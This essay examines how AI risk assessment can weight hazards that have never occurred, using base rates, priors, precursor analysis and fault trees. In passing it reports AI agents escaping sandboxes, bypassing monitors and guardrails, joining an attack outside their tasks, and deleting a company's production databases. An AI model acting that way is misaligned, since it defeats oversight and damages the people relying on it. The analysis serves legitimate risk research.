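# How much weight AI risk assessment should give to threats that have never happened

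## What makes an AI hazard unprecedented and what it means to give it weight

AI risk assessment means finding out how AI systems could cause harm, judging how likely and serious the harm would be, and deciding what to do about it. Developers do it before releasing a model, and insurers do it before selling a policy. Laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 now require it of the companies that build the most capable systems. In most industries, assessors start from a record of accidents. AI has a fast-growing record too, but it doesn't include several of the harms people fear most, because they have never happened.

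AI agents are programs that use an AI model to carry out whole tasks with tools such as a browser or a company's databases. One example of an unprecedented hazard is many agents that run on the same model acting against their instructions at the same time and causing $100 billion in damage. Assessors who work only from past incidents have solid evidence, but they will leave this hazard out because it has never happened. If they instead include whatever people can imagine, they will include this hazard but struggle to explain why they should exclude a worse one that is described just as fluently.

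### The basic terms

A hazard is a possible source of harm, whether or not it has ever caused any. High voltage is a hazard even when nobody touches the wire. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes much the same definition from international safety standards, which separate the hazard from the event (something that happens) and from the risk (the probability of harm combined with its severity). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) applies the distinction to AI capabilities. A model that can find flaws in software is a source of risk, but harm occurs only when an attacker uses that ability against a badly defended system.

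A threat model describes how a hazard could lead to harm, including who or what could cause the harm, by which steps, and with what result. The term causes some confusion because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, cybersecurity specialists use it for threats to a computer system, while people who work on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) sometimes use it for threats that a system poses.

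An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system did harm or misbehaved. A base rate is how often an event has happened in a defined set of past cases. Calculating one requires both a count of incidents and a measure of exposure, which is the amount of time, use or trials during which the event could have happened. US aviation rules, for instance, measure exposure in flight-hours and limit failures that would prevent safe flight to one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator uses plant-years and treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable.

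AI risk seldom has such a clear unit of measurement. In *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) reported that the developers OpenAI and Anthropic, together with security researchers, were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic model behaviour, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. That total is hard to interpret without the number of runs that produced it, and the companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Mills also reported that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its sandbox, a sealed test environment, in 1.5% of test runs. But these were adversarial tests in which escape was the only way to solve the task, so that rate is a poor guide to what the model does in an ordinary office.

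### Observed, imagined and not yet imagined

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sorts catastrophic events into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not observed, and those that nobody has yet imagined. It then builds a mathematical model of insurance on these categories. An unimagined event becomes an imagined one when someone writes down a new scenario, and an imagined event becomes an observed one when the disaster happens. Events never move in the other direction, assuming nobody forgets them.

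A hazard that has never occurred can still be described in detail. A US government programme for terrorism insurance asks insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, at eleven on a Tuesday morning, with a light wind from the southwest. No such attack has happened in any city. Carpenter and colleagues want the same sort of exercise for AI, to counter what the writer Nassim Taleb called the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst event people remember is the worst that can happen.

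An unprecedented hazard is one whose full path to harm nobody has observed, though people may have observed parts of it. Any such hazard that an assessor can name is an imagined one. Unimagined hazards cannot be listed, so an assessor can only leave room for them, and *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) recommends an ample buffer in the assessed risk for this reason. The same paper adds a class that the three-way division does not show, "unknown knowns", which are hazards that follow from things people already understand but that the assessment missed because of a blind spot in its method. They tend to surface after deployment.

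A more basic objection is that imagined AI harms may not be risks at all. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) argues that where nobody has seen a system's effects and they are hard to predict, both the harm and its probability are unknown, so the word "risk" does not apply. That seems right for events nobody has imagined. It fits the example hazard less well, since anyone can describe the harm, and some of the steps towards it have happened often enough to be counted. The paper's other objection is harder to answer. It is that somebody decides which harms count as risks, and that decision involves value judgments whether or not anyone then puts a number on the risk.

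### Degrees of precedent

Hazards can also be more or less unprecedented, and much of the argument over whether an AI danger is "speculative" is about how much it differs from any recorded event.

A hazard departs least from precedent when only its scale is new. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) recounts how an AI coding agent deleted production databases at the company PocketOS Software in April 2026. If the same deletion happened at ten thousand companies in one afternoon, only its size would be new. A hazard with a new cause departs further from precedent. Terrorists have tried to make chemical weapons before, but the people who want to make them are mostly not the people who know how, and Carpenter and colleagues describe an AI model that supplies the missing expertise.

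Other hazards are new combinations of known steps. The episodes Mills lists include sandbox escapes, hijacked websites and attempts to bypass monitors. Human hackers have also broken into power grids. If an AI agent did all of this in sequence and blacked out a city, the combination would be unprecedented even though each step had some precedent.

A hazard that works by a wholly new mechanism is the furthest from the record. Any example is imperfect, because someone has already imagined it. Copies of a model might, for instance, settle on the same harmful plan without exchanging messages, because they reason alike, which is not how human conspiracies work. Wholly new mechanisms probably do exist, since AI executives told Mills that models often get past guardrails by a technique that may never have occurred to a human.

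The amount of evidence available depends on how much a hazard differs from past events. When a known kind of harm could occur at a new scale, the assessor has an existing rate and must decide how far to extrapolate from it, but when the mechanism itself is new, there may be only an argument to assess.

### Three senses of weight

Giving a hazard weight can mean listing it, assigning it a probability, or spending effort and money on it. People switch between these meanings, and a hazard can rank high in one sense and low in another.

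Many hazards can be missed when a risk assessment lists what it will cover. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed developers' published policies for severe risks and gave one of them 0% for justifying its exclusions. The policy left out nuclear and radiological risks, manipulation, and the use of AI for AI research without explaining why. It also scored 0% for identifying unknown risks because it had no procedure for finding them. A hazard left out at this stage is given no probability or budget, and nobody has to defend the decision.

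A hazard can attract a great deal of safety work even if no one has estimated its probability. Developers mostly tie their safeguards to capability thresholds, which are set levels of model ability. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds serve as a proxy for risk but don't express how likely or severe the harm is. They mention loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction, as a risk that is hard to quantify for lack of historical data.

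Aviation, by contrast, devotes enormous resources to preventing failures that would bring down an airliner, even though their probability is tiny. The probability is tiny partly because of those resources, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a reason to stop spending.

When a probability estimate does exist, it can change the budget greatly. If the example hazard has a one in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year, the expected loss is $100 million a year, but at one in 100,000 it is $1 million. Two careful people could easily disagree by that factor of 100 about the probability of an event that has never happened.

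### Underweighting and overweighting

Underweighting a hazard means giving it less influence than the stakes and the evidence available at the time justify, and overweighting it means giving it more. This means that neither a later disaster nor a decade without one proves that the assessor got the weight wrong.

Underweighting is the more obvious danger, because the harm can arrive when nobody has prepared for it. This can happen without negligence. Carpenter and colleagues show that an analyst who works only from observed events will miss the expected losses from every possible event she does not think of, so her total will be too low.

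The harms of overweighting are more diffuse. Money and attention that go to an empty threat are not available for a real one, including the attention of the few people who understand the technology, and rules against the empty threat restrict people who would have done no harm. Carpenter and colleagues use the word "hyperanxiety" and consider a regulator who delays or prohibits a technology because of an inflated estimate. Something milder may already be happening in insurance. Allen (2026) treats the withdrawal of insurers as a brake on AI in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, an analysis for the think tank CSIS. That is a drawback even if the insurers are right to be cautious, but their withdrawal counts as overweighting only if the evidence does not justify it.

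Overweighting is also harder to detect afterwards. When a feared event doesn't happen, the threat may not have been real, the precautions may have worked, or everyone may have been lucky, and there is often no good way to tell which. An assessor can't correct for both overweighting and underweighting by always adjusting in one direction, because the same flaw can cause either error. Jackson and colleagues observe that an assessment that ignores how capabilities, attackers and defences interact can be too high or too low. For example, someone who counts how a model helps attackers but not how it helps defenders will overestimate the risk.

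### Why frontier AI is harder than a reactor or an aircraft

Other industries have also had to assess risks with few past disasters to study. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the probability of a catastrophic reactor failure by breaking it down into smaller failures and giving each one a probability. Jackson and colleagues explain that this was possible because engineers could specify and bound in advance the ways a reactor might fail.

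There is no complete list of the ways a general-purpose model can fail. People use it for writing, programming, chemistry and running other software, and each new use can bring new kinds of failure. Its effects also depend heavily on context. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that developers often do not anticipate how and where people will use a system, and that anyone measuring the risk has to guess. One type of aircraft accumulates safe flying hours for decades, but AI developers replace their models far sooner, and a clean record for an old model is doubtful evidence about a more capable one with access to more tools.

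Carpenter and colleagues compare frontier AI with medicine. When a new drug appears, regulators may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like, how to test for it and roughly what it costs. Medicine took more than a century to build up that knowledge. Assessors of frontier AI may not know what kinds of harm to look for or how often they will occur.

### The example hazard, step by step

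The example hazard is easier than that, because its injury is plain financial damage. Its path to harm has five steps, and the record on them is uneven:

1. Many organisations give agents that run on one model the power to change or delete things of value. This is already happening. Insurers call the resulting worry accumulation risk, which PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI’s Hidden Ceiling?* (2026) describes as one shared model or event generating simultaneous losses.
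2. Agents act against their instructions. Developers have observed this many times, mostly in testing.
3. They do so in large numbers at once. There is a partial precedent in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which about 700 OpenAI agents joined despite recognising that it lay outside their tasks, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), though the experiment involved several models rather than one.
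4. Their actions destroy or disable something valuable. A single agent did this at PocketOS.
5. The damage outruns everyone's attempts to contain it and reaches $100 billion. Nobody has observed this.

Nobody has observed a fault in one model setting off agents at many unconnected companies on the same day. Such an event could cause $100 billion in damage without a huge loss at any single company. Ten thousand companies losing $10 million each would reach that total, as would a million companies losing $100,000 each. California's SB 53 counts an event as catastrophic above $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths, so the total would be 100 times the law's damage threshold.

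So the example hazard is new mainly in its scale and combination, though the shared fault may also be a new cause. The deletion at PocketOS and the attack on Hugging Face are precursors to it, meaning observed events that complete some but not all of the steps to a feared harm. They are good evidence that agents can take those steps, but much weaker evidence about the fifth step, whose outcome depends on backups, access limits and how quickly somebody notices.

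## What past events can say about something that has never happened

The most basic evidence about an event that has never happened is how much time or use has gone by without it. Statisticians call this situation a zero-numerator problem, because the observed rate is a fraction with zero on top. A rate of zero suggests that the event is unlikely, but it doesn't imply a probability of zero, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. For example, an airline that has never had a fatal crash could still have one.

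Suppose an assessor counts from the start of 2023, roughly when developers began connecting language models to tools. By the end of 2026, she has counted four years without the example hazard, a $100 billion disaster caused by many agents at once. She wants to know the chance that it happens in 2027.

### Three answers from four clean years

She can start by asking how high the annual chance could be before four clean years in a row would be very unlikely. If the chance is p each year, the probability of four clean years is (1 − p)^4. That falls to 5% when p is about 53%, so 53% is her 95% upper bound. For longer records, the rule of three approximates this bound as 3/n after n trials without an event. With only four years it gives 75%, which is far too high. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, advise using it only with at least 30 observations.

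To get a best guess rather than an upper bound, she needs a prior, meaning a belief about p from before she looked at the record. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every value of p between 0 and 100% as equally likely at the start. His rule of succession then gives a 1/(n+2) chance of the disaster next year after n clean years, or about 17% after four. The result is the same as if she had added two imaginary years to the record, one with the disaster and one without.

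The Jeffreys prior adds only half an imaginary year of each kind, so the estimate becomes 0.5/(n+1), which is 10%. Quigley and colleagues also get 10% from their formula, 2/(5n), which approximates an estimate designed to keep the largest expected error small.

The gap between 17% and 10% comes entirely from the choice of prior. This choice hardly matters when there is plenty of data, but Winkler and colleagues show that it matters a great deal when the count is zero. They also object that these supposedly neutral priors aren't neutral. Both put half their probability on values of p above 50%. In the example, p is the annual chance of a $100 billion disaster, and hardly anyone in 2023 believed that chance was as likely to be above 50% as below it.

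They advise using a prior that reflects what people actually know. They imagine a new contrast agent for X-rays that 167 patients have received without a serious reaction. The older agent causes such a reaction in about 0.15% of patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, twelve times the known risk of the old one. If doctors instead start from the belief that the new agent is probably about as safe as the old one, their estimate after 167 patients is 0.022%. An AI risk assessor has no older product with a known rate of $100 billion disasters on which to base such a prior.

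Her four clean years also can't settle the disagreements that matter most, such as whether a hazard's annual chance is one in 1,000 or one in 100,000. Four clean years are almost equally likely in both cases, with a probability of 99.6% in the first and 99.996% in the second. She would need about 3,000 clean years to bring the upper bound down to one in 1,000.

Using the upper bound to be on the safe side can make a danger look smaller. Winkler and colleagues give the example of Smith's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder came out at 1.8% with the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate, but at 5.3% with their best estimate of that rate. An AI developer could make the same mistake with a monitor that has never raised a false alarm, since a deliberately high estimate of its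 false-alarm rate makes the first real alarm easier to dismiss.

### From years to model releases

The assessor could count model releases instead of years. If developers released 40 major models in those four years (an illustrative number), she would have 40 trials without the event rather than four.

| What she estimates | 95% upper bound | Laplace | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year, from 4 clean years | 53% | 17% | 10% |
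| Next release, from 40 clean releases | 7% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| A year with 10 releases, from 40 clean releases | 53% | 20% | 10.5% |
| A year with 20 releases, from 40 clean releases | 78% | 33% | 18% |

The figures for a single release look much more comforting because they cover a much shorter period. When she converts them back to a year with ten releases, the past average, they are close to the original annual figures.

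Growth makes a bigger difference. If developers release 20 models next year, every annual figure rises, even though the record still contains no such event. The effect is stronger if she counts agent runs and use doubles every year, because next year's runs will then roughly equal all the runs so far. In that case the upper bound is about 95%, and the Laplace and Jeffreys estimates are about 50% and 29%.

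But counting each run as a trial is questionable, because the formulas assume independent trials and runs of one model aren't independent tests for a fault that every copy shares. A model release is probably closer to an independent trial of the example hazard, which leaves her with dozens of observations rather than billions.

### A clean record for a system that keeps changing

The formulas also assume that the probability stays the same from trial to trial. Quigley and colleagues give a hospital example in which it may have changed. Staff had inserted about 500 feeding tubes with two serious incidents, a rate of 0.4%. The hospital then required a radiologist to check each placement, and the next 125 insertions went well. It made sense to start a new count because the old one described a different procedure, but 125 insertions were too few to show whether the risk had fallen. Under the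 rule of three, the risk could be as high as 2.4%, which would be worse than before, while their formula gave 0.32%, a slight improvement.

AI developers constantly change the procedure. Both precursors to the example hazard, the database deletion at PocketOS and the attack on Hugging Face, happened in 2026. If agents before 2026 were too weak, or had too little access, to cause $100 billion in damage, then the first three of the four years without such damage hardly count as exposure. With only one relevant year, the upper bound is 95% and the two estimates are 33% and 25%, but these numbers mostly reflect how little one year can show.

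Change can also make a system safer. Developers fix faults and companies improve their backups, so an old record might overstate the present risk. The assessor could weight each past year by how closely that year's agents resemble the current ones, but she would have to get those weights from tests of what the agents can do, because they can't be worked out from the number of years without an incident.

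Extinction raises a further problem because survivors will find no extinction in their past, whether the risk was high or low. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) concludes that people therefore systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy all observers. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) argues that the historical record isn't biased in this way. One reason to agree is that a high risk would also have made it less likely that anyone survived to look. The dispute doesn't affect the example hazard, because an event causing $100 billion in damage would leave many people alive to record it.

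### Extrapolating from small events to large ones

When no event of the right size has been observed, assessors can sometimes extrapolate from smaller ones. Scientists estimate the risk from large asteroids this way. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that people have observed thousands of small impacts, and that scientists can extend the relationship between an asteroid's energy and the frequency of impacts to sizes nobody has seen hit the Earth. Physics also gives a rough estimate of how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. The method works because small and large asteroids obey the same laws and don't adapt to what people do. Astronomers can also look for large asteroids directly.

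Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried something similar with deaths in a public database of AI incidents. He fitted several standard curves to the data and extended them to an incident that kills eight billion people. Some of the curves gave a probability of zero. A Pareto curve, which allows for far more extreme events, gave as much as one in 10,000 a year. None of the curves passed a statistical test of fit. He warns that the results deserve great scepticism because the data included at most a few dozen deadly incidents.

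The same difficulty arises when incidents are measured by financial loss. Suppose that 100 agent incidents a year each cost more than $1 million. A $100 billion incident is five tenfold steps larger. If each step makes incidents ten times rarer, the example hazard should happen about once in 1,000 years. If each step makes them only five times rarer, it should happen about once in 30 years, and if each step makes them thirty times rarer, about once in 240,000 years. Good data on small losses could show how much rarer incidents become between $1 million and $10 million, but not whether the same pattern continues for four more steps.

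The frequency of small losses may not show how likely the example hazard is. Most small losses probably come from one agent making a mistake at one company, whereas the example hazard needs a fault that affects thousands of companies at once. Small mistakes could be common while shared faults are rare, or the other way round.

### Counting precursors

Precursors can be more informative than small losses because they are partial versions of the feared event. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has studied them systematically since 1979 and describes its method in *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*. Plant operators report equipment failures and other unusual events, and NRC staff pick out those that might have led to reactor core damage and calculate how close each one came to causing it.

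If an event such as a loss of outside power has already set off an emergency, the staff calculate the probability that core damage would follow. If a safety system was merely out of order, they calculate how much the outage raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, as "important" if it is at least one in 10,000, and as "significant" if it is at least one in 1,000.

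In July 2024, a reactor at the South Texas Project lost its outside power. It shut down automatically, and the emergency generators started. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists the probability of core damage as four in a million. Operators filed 165 reports in 2024. NRC staff screened out 141 and found nine precursors among the rest, plus a tenth through an inspection.

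Between 2015 and 2024 the NRC identified 74 precursors, two of which accounted for about 65% of the total risk. A simple count would have given those two the same weight as the others. Similarly, the tens of thousands of AI incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating could include two or three that matter more than all the others combined.

An assessor needs to estimate the probability that each incident would have grown into a disaster. NRC staff calculate this probability with a computer model of each plant, a kind of causal tree that covers the remaining safety systems. An AI assessor has nothing as detailed for the thousands of companies where agents work, so she has to use her judgement. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that she gives the PocketOS deletion a one in a million chance of having grown into the example hazard, and the Hugging Face attack one in 1,000. Together these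 suggest a risk of about 0.1% for 2026, nearly all of it from the Hugging Face attack. A colleague who prefers one in 100,000 for that attack can say what would have stopped the agents, and the two of them can check whether those barriers existed. They would find it harder to argue usefully about whether to use Laplace or Jeffreys.

### Choosing a wider reference class

The assessor can also place the hazard in a broader group of events that have happened, called a reference class. For the example hazard, this could be software faults that hit many companies on the same day, like the CrowdStrike update that crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024. It could also be major cyberattacks, or the worst accidents in the early decades of new technologies. Each class has a different base rate, and there is no rule for choosing the right one, which is known as the reference class problem.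 Narrowing the class makes its cases more similar to the hazard but usually leaves fewer of them.

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt looks at a very wide class of events. He argues that stories are good for conveying a risk but bad for predicting the future, because most are too specific to be probable. The example hazard is open to this objection, since requiring many agents, a single model and $100 billion in damage makes it easier to analyse but less likely than AI disasters in general.

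Historical analogies are a looser way to use past events. Miller (2026), in *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, pairs thirteen ways that superintelligent AI could go wrong with historical cases. A few hundred Spaniards under Pizarro took over the Inca Empire by capturing its ruler during a civil war, and the East India Company began as a trading firm and ended up governing much of India. Some of his less dramatic cases are closer to the example hazard. Engineers know that many of the old systems controlling power grids are insecure, but they can't switch them off because a long outage of those controls could bring down the grid. Companies that depend on AI agents could have the same problem when the agents go wrong.

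Analogies like these show that a mechanism is possible and sometimes how it works, but not how often it leads to disaster. Miller collects cases that ended badly and leaves out the conquests that failed and the companies that never became governments. An assessor can't calculate a base rate without counting those cases too. When a reader pointed out that successful defences were missing, Miller agreed that including them would have made the essay stronger.

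### Freitas-Groff's estimates

Freitas-Groff's exercise is a serious attempt to put numbers on reference classes for the most extreme AI hazard. He asked how likely it is that superhuman artificial general intelligence, meaning AI more capable than people across the board, causes human extinction by 2070. Depending on how he chose and combined the classes, he got anything from one in 10,000 to one in six. His estimates over fifty years show how much each class can vary on its own:

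| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that faced a newly capable species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products with serious defects | almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Deaths from AI systems so far | 0 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other proposed causes of human extinction | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |

Much of the spread in the estimates comes from deciding what counts as a case. About half of all species of large animals died out soon after humans arrived, which suggests a probability of 50%. But humans are only one of eight species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, none of the others has caused an extinction, so dividing by eight gives 6%. If the relevant class is all 450 or so primates, the same extinctions give 0.1%.

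No invention has wiped out humanity, so he applied the Jeffreys formula to inventions that people at the time might have feared would do so. Sorting them into about ten categories gives a 4.5% chance of extinction in the first ten years after an invention, while counting about 90 inventions separately gives 0.5%. He expects these estimates to be too high because they start from even odds of extinction and ignore everything else people know.

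The method of averaging matters too. For the fifty-year estimates, the ordinary weighted average across the classes is just under 4%. The geometric mean, which gives very small numbers more influence, is 0.03%, less than a hundredth of that. Freitas-Groff also replaces estimates of zero with the next lowest value. This is reasonable, since a single zero would otherwise make the geometric mean zero regardless of the other estimates, but it means that his method partly guarantees a result above zero.

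He thinks the reference classes give a reason for concern that doesn't depend on speculation, but that most of them don't support a greater than even chance of doom. He also points out that the more people rely on the comparison with what humans did to other animals, the more they should worry about AI. This seems to be the most useful result, because people who disagree about the probability of doom can instead discuss whether that comparison is a good one.

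### Whether AI catastrophe has a reference class at all

Narayanan and Kapoor think probability estimates of extinction from AI should play no part in public policy. They argue that such an extinction has no reference class because it is "an event like no other", and they contrast it with events that have closer precedents. Car insurers' choice of which past drivers to use might change their estimates by only 20% or so. Greece leaving the euro would have been unprecedented in 2015, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock could still group it with failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements. Forecasters of AI risk are mainly unsure whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and they can learn nothing about either from extinct animals or the Industrial Revolution.

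Narayanan and Kapoor add that this uniqueness is "a matter of degree, not kind". If so, past cases gradually become weaker evidence as the resemblance fades. Freitas-Groff responds to the complaint that the method ends in "reference-class tennis", where each side keeps proposing its own favourite class. He argues that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which ones a person has to believe in to get a high or a low number.

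That is a fair defence of comparing reference classes, but not of treating their average as a probability. A government couldn't justify costly restrictions on AI with a figure that changes by a factor of 100 depending on the type of average. The objection therefore largely succeeds for extinction. We can use reference classes to see what people are assuming, but not to determine which of the numbers between one in 10,000 and one in six is right.

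The objection is weaker against the example hazard, which doesn't require superintelligence or a new kind of harm. An assessor can count how often agents disobey instructions in tests and how often a software fault has hit thousands of companies on the same day. She has no record of the two happening together, so she still has to work out how one could lead to the other.

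## Estimating a risk from the steps that would lead to harm

We can't measure the frequency of an event that has never happened, but we can often measure the frequency of the steps that would lead to it. A risk model sets out those steps, with a probability or range for each, and uses them to estimate the overall frequency. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, divide the work into building a scenario and estimating how likely and how harmful it is. They argue that neither is much use alone, because a scenario without numbers doesn't show how much to spend on prevention, and estimates made without a scenario tend to cover whatever is easy to measure. An AI model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities, for example, is only an input to a risk model.

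### Fault trees and event trees

An event tree works forwards from something going wrong. Suppose a reactor loses its outside power once in ten years, its emergency generators fail one time in 100, and the operators fail to restore power in time one time in ten. All three failures would then occur together, damaging the core, about once in 10,000 years.

A fault tree works backwards from the disaster. Engineers ask what could cause it, then what could cause each of those causes, until they reach parts whose failure rates they know. If an event requires every cause in a group, they multiply the causes' probabilities. If any one cause is enough, they add the probabilities and subtract a little for cases in which two occur together. They often use fault trees to work out the probabilities at each branch of an event tree.

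Jackson and colleagues describe the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of both methods. A team under the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen analysed two American plants and estimated the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an upper bound of about one in 3,000. The operating record alone could not have supported an estimate that low. After 300 reactor-years without a meltdown, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of one in 100 per reactor per year.

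In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis judged the study's methods sound but its error ranges far too narrow, and could not tell whether its estimates were too high or too low. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor core at Three Mile Island partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators, misreading their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. The study had identified small leaks and human error as large parts of the risk, while regulators at the time worried more about a giant pipe breaking.

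The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five have melted down, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, five times the study's central estimate but within its upper bound. The comparison is loose, because Chernobyl had a very different design and operators improved their plants after each accident. Still, being wrong by a factor of about five is a good result for an estimate of something that had hardly ever happened. Such estimates are weakest when one event can disable several safety systems at once, as at Fukushima, where three reactors melted down because a tsunami knocked out systems that were supposed to back each other up.

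### The example hazard as five steps

The example hazard has five steps, starting with organisations giving agents power over valuable things and ending with $100 billion in damage. If each step has a 10% chance in a given year, given that the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has a one in 100,000 chance. If each has a 30% chance, the chain has about a one in 400 chance. Few people could justify choosing 10% over 30% for any single step, but using 30% for all five raises the expected loss from $1 million a year to $243 million.

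The equal probabilities are only an illustration, and for this hazard they are too low for the first two steps. Organisations already give agents such power, and agents already disobey, so both steps are close to certain in any year. If the other three steps each have a 10% probability, the estimate rises to about one in 1,000.

The estimate also depends on how many steps the path is divided into. If an assessor splits the same path into ten steps and still gives each one 30%, the estimate falls from about one in 400 to about one in 170,000, though the risk itself is the same. Each smaller step should have had a probability of about 55%, but people don't reliably raise their estimates when the steps get smaller, so a long chain can make almost any danger look negligible.

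Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. Someone who instead estimates how often each step happens on its own is assuming that the steps are independent. Jackson and colleagues find that most current AI risk models rely on this assumption and that it is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection.

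Multiplying the average probabilities of the steps can greatly underestimate the risk. Suppose harm requires five steps. In one year out of ten, a widely used model has a hidden fault that gives each step a 55% chance of happening, and in the other years each step has a 5% chance. Each step's average chance is 10%, so multiplying the averages gives a yearly risk of one in 100,000. The true risk is about one in 200, because nearly all of it comes from the years with the fault.

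The same numbers show why precursors deserve so much attention. Once the first step has happened, the probability that the fault exists rises from 10% to 55%, and the chance that the other four steps follow is about 5%, compared with 0.01% if the steps were independent.

Dependence between steps can also reduce a risk. If small early losses lead companies to restrict what their agents can delete, the later steps become less likely.

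There may also be several routes to the same harm. Agents might disobey because of a flaw from training, a bad update, an attacker's hidden commands or messages from other agents. Ten independent routes, each with a chance of one in 100,000, give a total chance of about one in 10,000. Steinhardt's objection that specific stories are improbable applies to each route, but any one of them is enough to cause the harm. An assessor who studies only the most vivid route leaves out the risk from the others.

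### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues, in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why engineers can't simply draw a fault tree for a language model. For a power network, engineers can combine the failure rates of the generators, lines and transformers, but a neural network doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates. It may also fail in ways that the tree doesn't include.

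Their version therefore starts from a checklist of the system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world, and the areas of society it could affect. Assessors trace paths forwards from each capability to possible harms, and backwards from each harm to whatever would make it possible. They consider what could go wrong both if the system is good at a task and if it is bad at it. They then place each harm's likelihood and severity in broad bands, typically a factor of ten wide, and write down the assumptions behind each choice.

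*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) quotes the formula that Wisakanto's team suggests for likelihood. The formula multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability of harm if they misuse it. This suits a terrorist using a chatbot better than the example hazard, which needs no human wrongdoer. To apply the formula to that hazard, an assessor would have to replace human misuse with disobedience by the agents themselves.

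Broad ranges avoid false precision, but they can leave a decision-maker with very little to go on. If an assessor can say only that each of the five steps has a chance between 1% and 10%, the chance of all five happening is anywhere between one in ten billion and one in 100,000.

### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

Murray and his co-authors work at SaferAI, a research organisation that has published some of the most detailed AI risk models so far. They first choose scenarios and break them into measurable quantities. They then estimate the risk without AI, choose indicators such as benchmark scores, and ask experts how each quantity would change if a model reached a given score. Finally, they run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each quantity from its range and records the resulting loss. From the spread of losses, an assessor could say, for instance,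 that she is 90% confident annual damage will exceed $1 billion.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. It calculates the yearly loss from each kind by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.

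The example they publish in full is ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees. The attackers are gangs of about ten people who break in through a flaw in a public website or device, steal files, encrypt the victim's systems and demand money. Before AI enters the calculation, the chain looks like this:

| Step | Most likely chance | Range | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in | 60% | 25–90% | Few known flaws have reliable attack code |
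| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% | About half of companies have advanced detection software |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% | 34% of medium-sized companies use multi-factor login |
| Map the network | 85% | 70–95% | Small companies often have undivided networks |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% | 34% of UK businesses keep an isolated backup |
| Gather sensitive files | 90% | 75–95% | 17% of small businesses encrypt their data |
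| Keep control from outside | 90% | 80–100% | Few small companies filter outgoing traffic |
| Copy the files out | 85% | 70–90% | Few have tools that would detect it |
| Encrypt the systems | 80% | 60–90% | 58% of backups fail during recovery |

Each step has at least a 50% chance of success, but the chance that all of them succeed is only 6.4%. The most likely values for the other quantities are ten gangs, 200 attempts per gang a year, and $815,000 in ransom and recovery costs per successful attack. Multiplying these figures gives about 128 successful attacks and $104 million in damage a year. The simulation uses the full range of values for each quantity, so its average can differ from this estimate.

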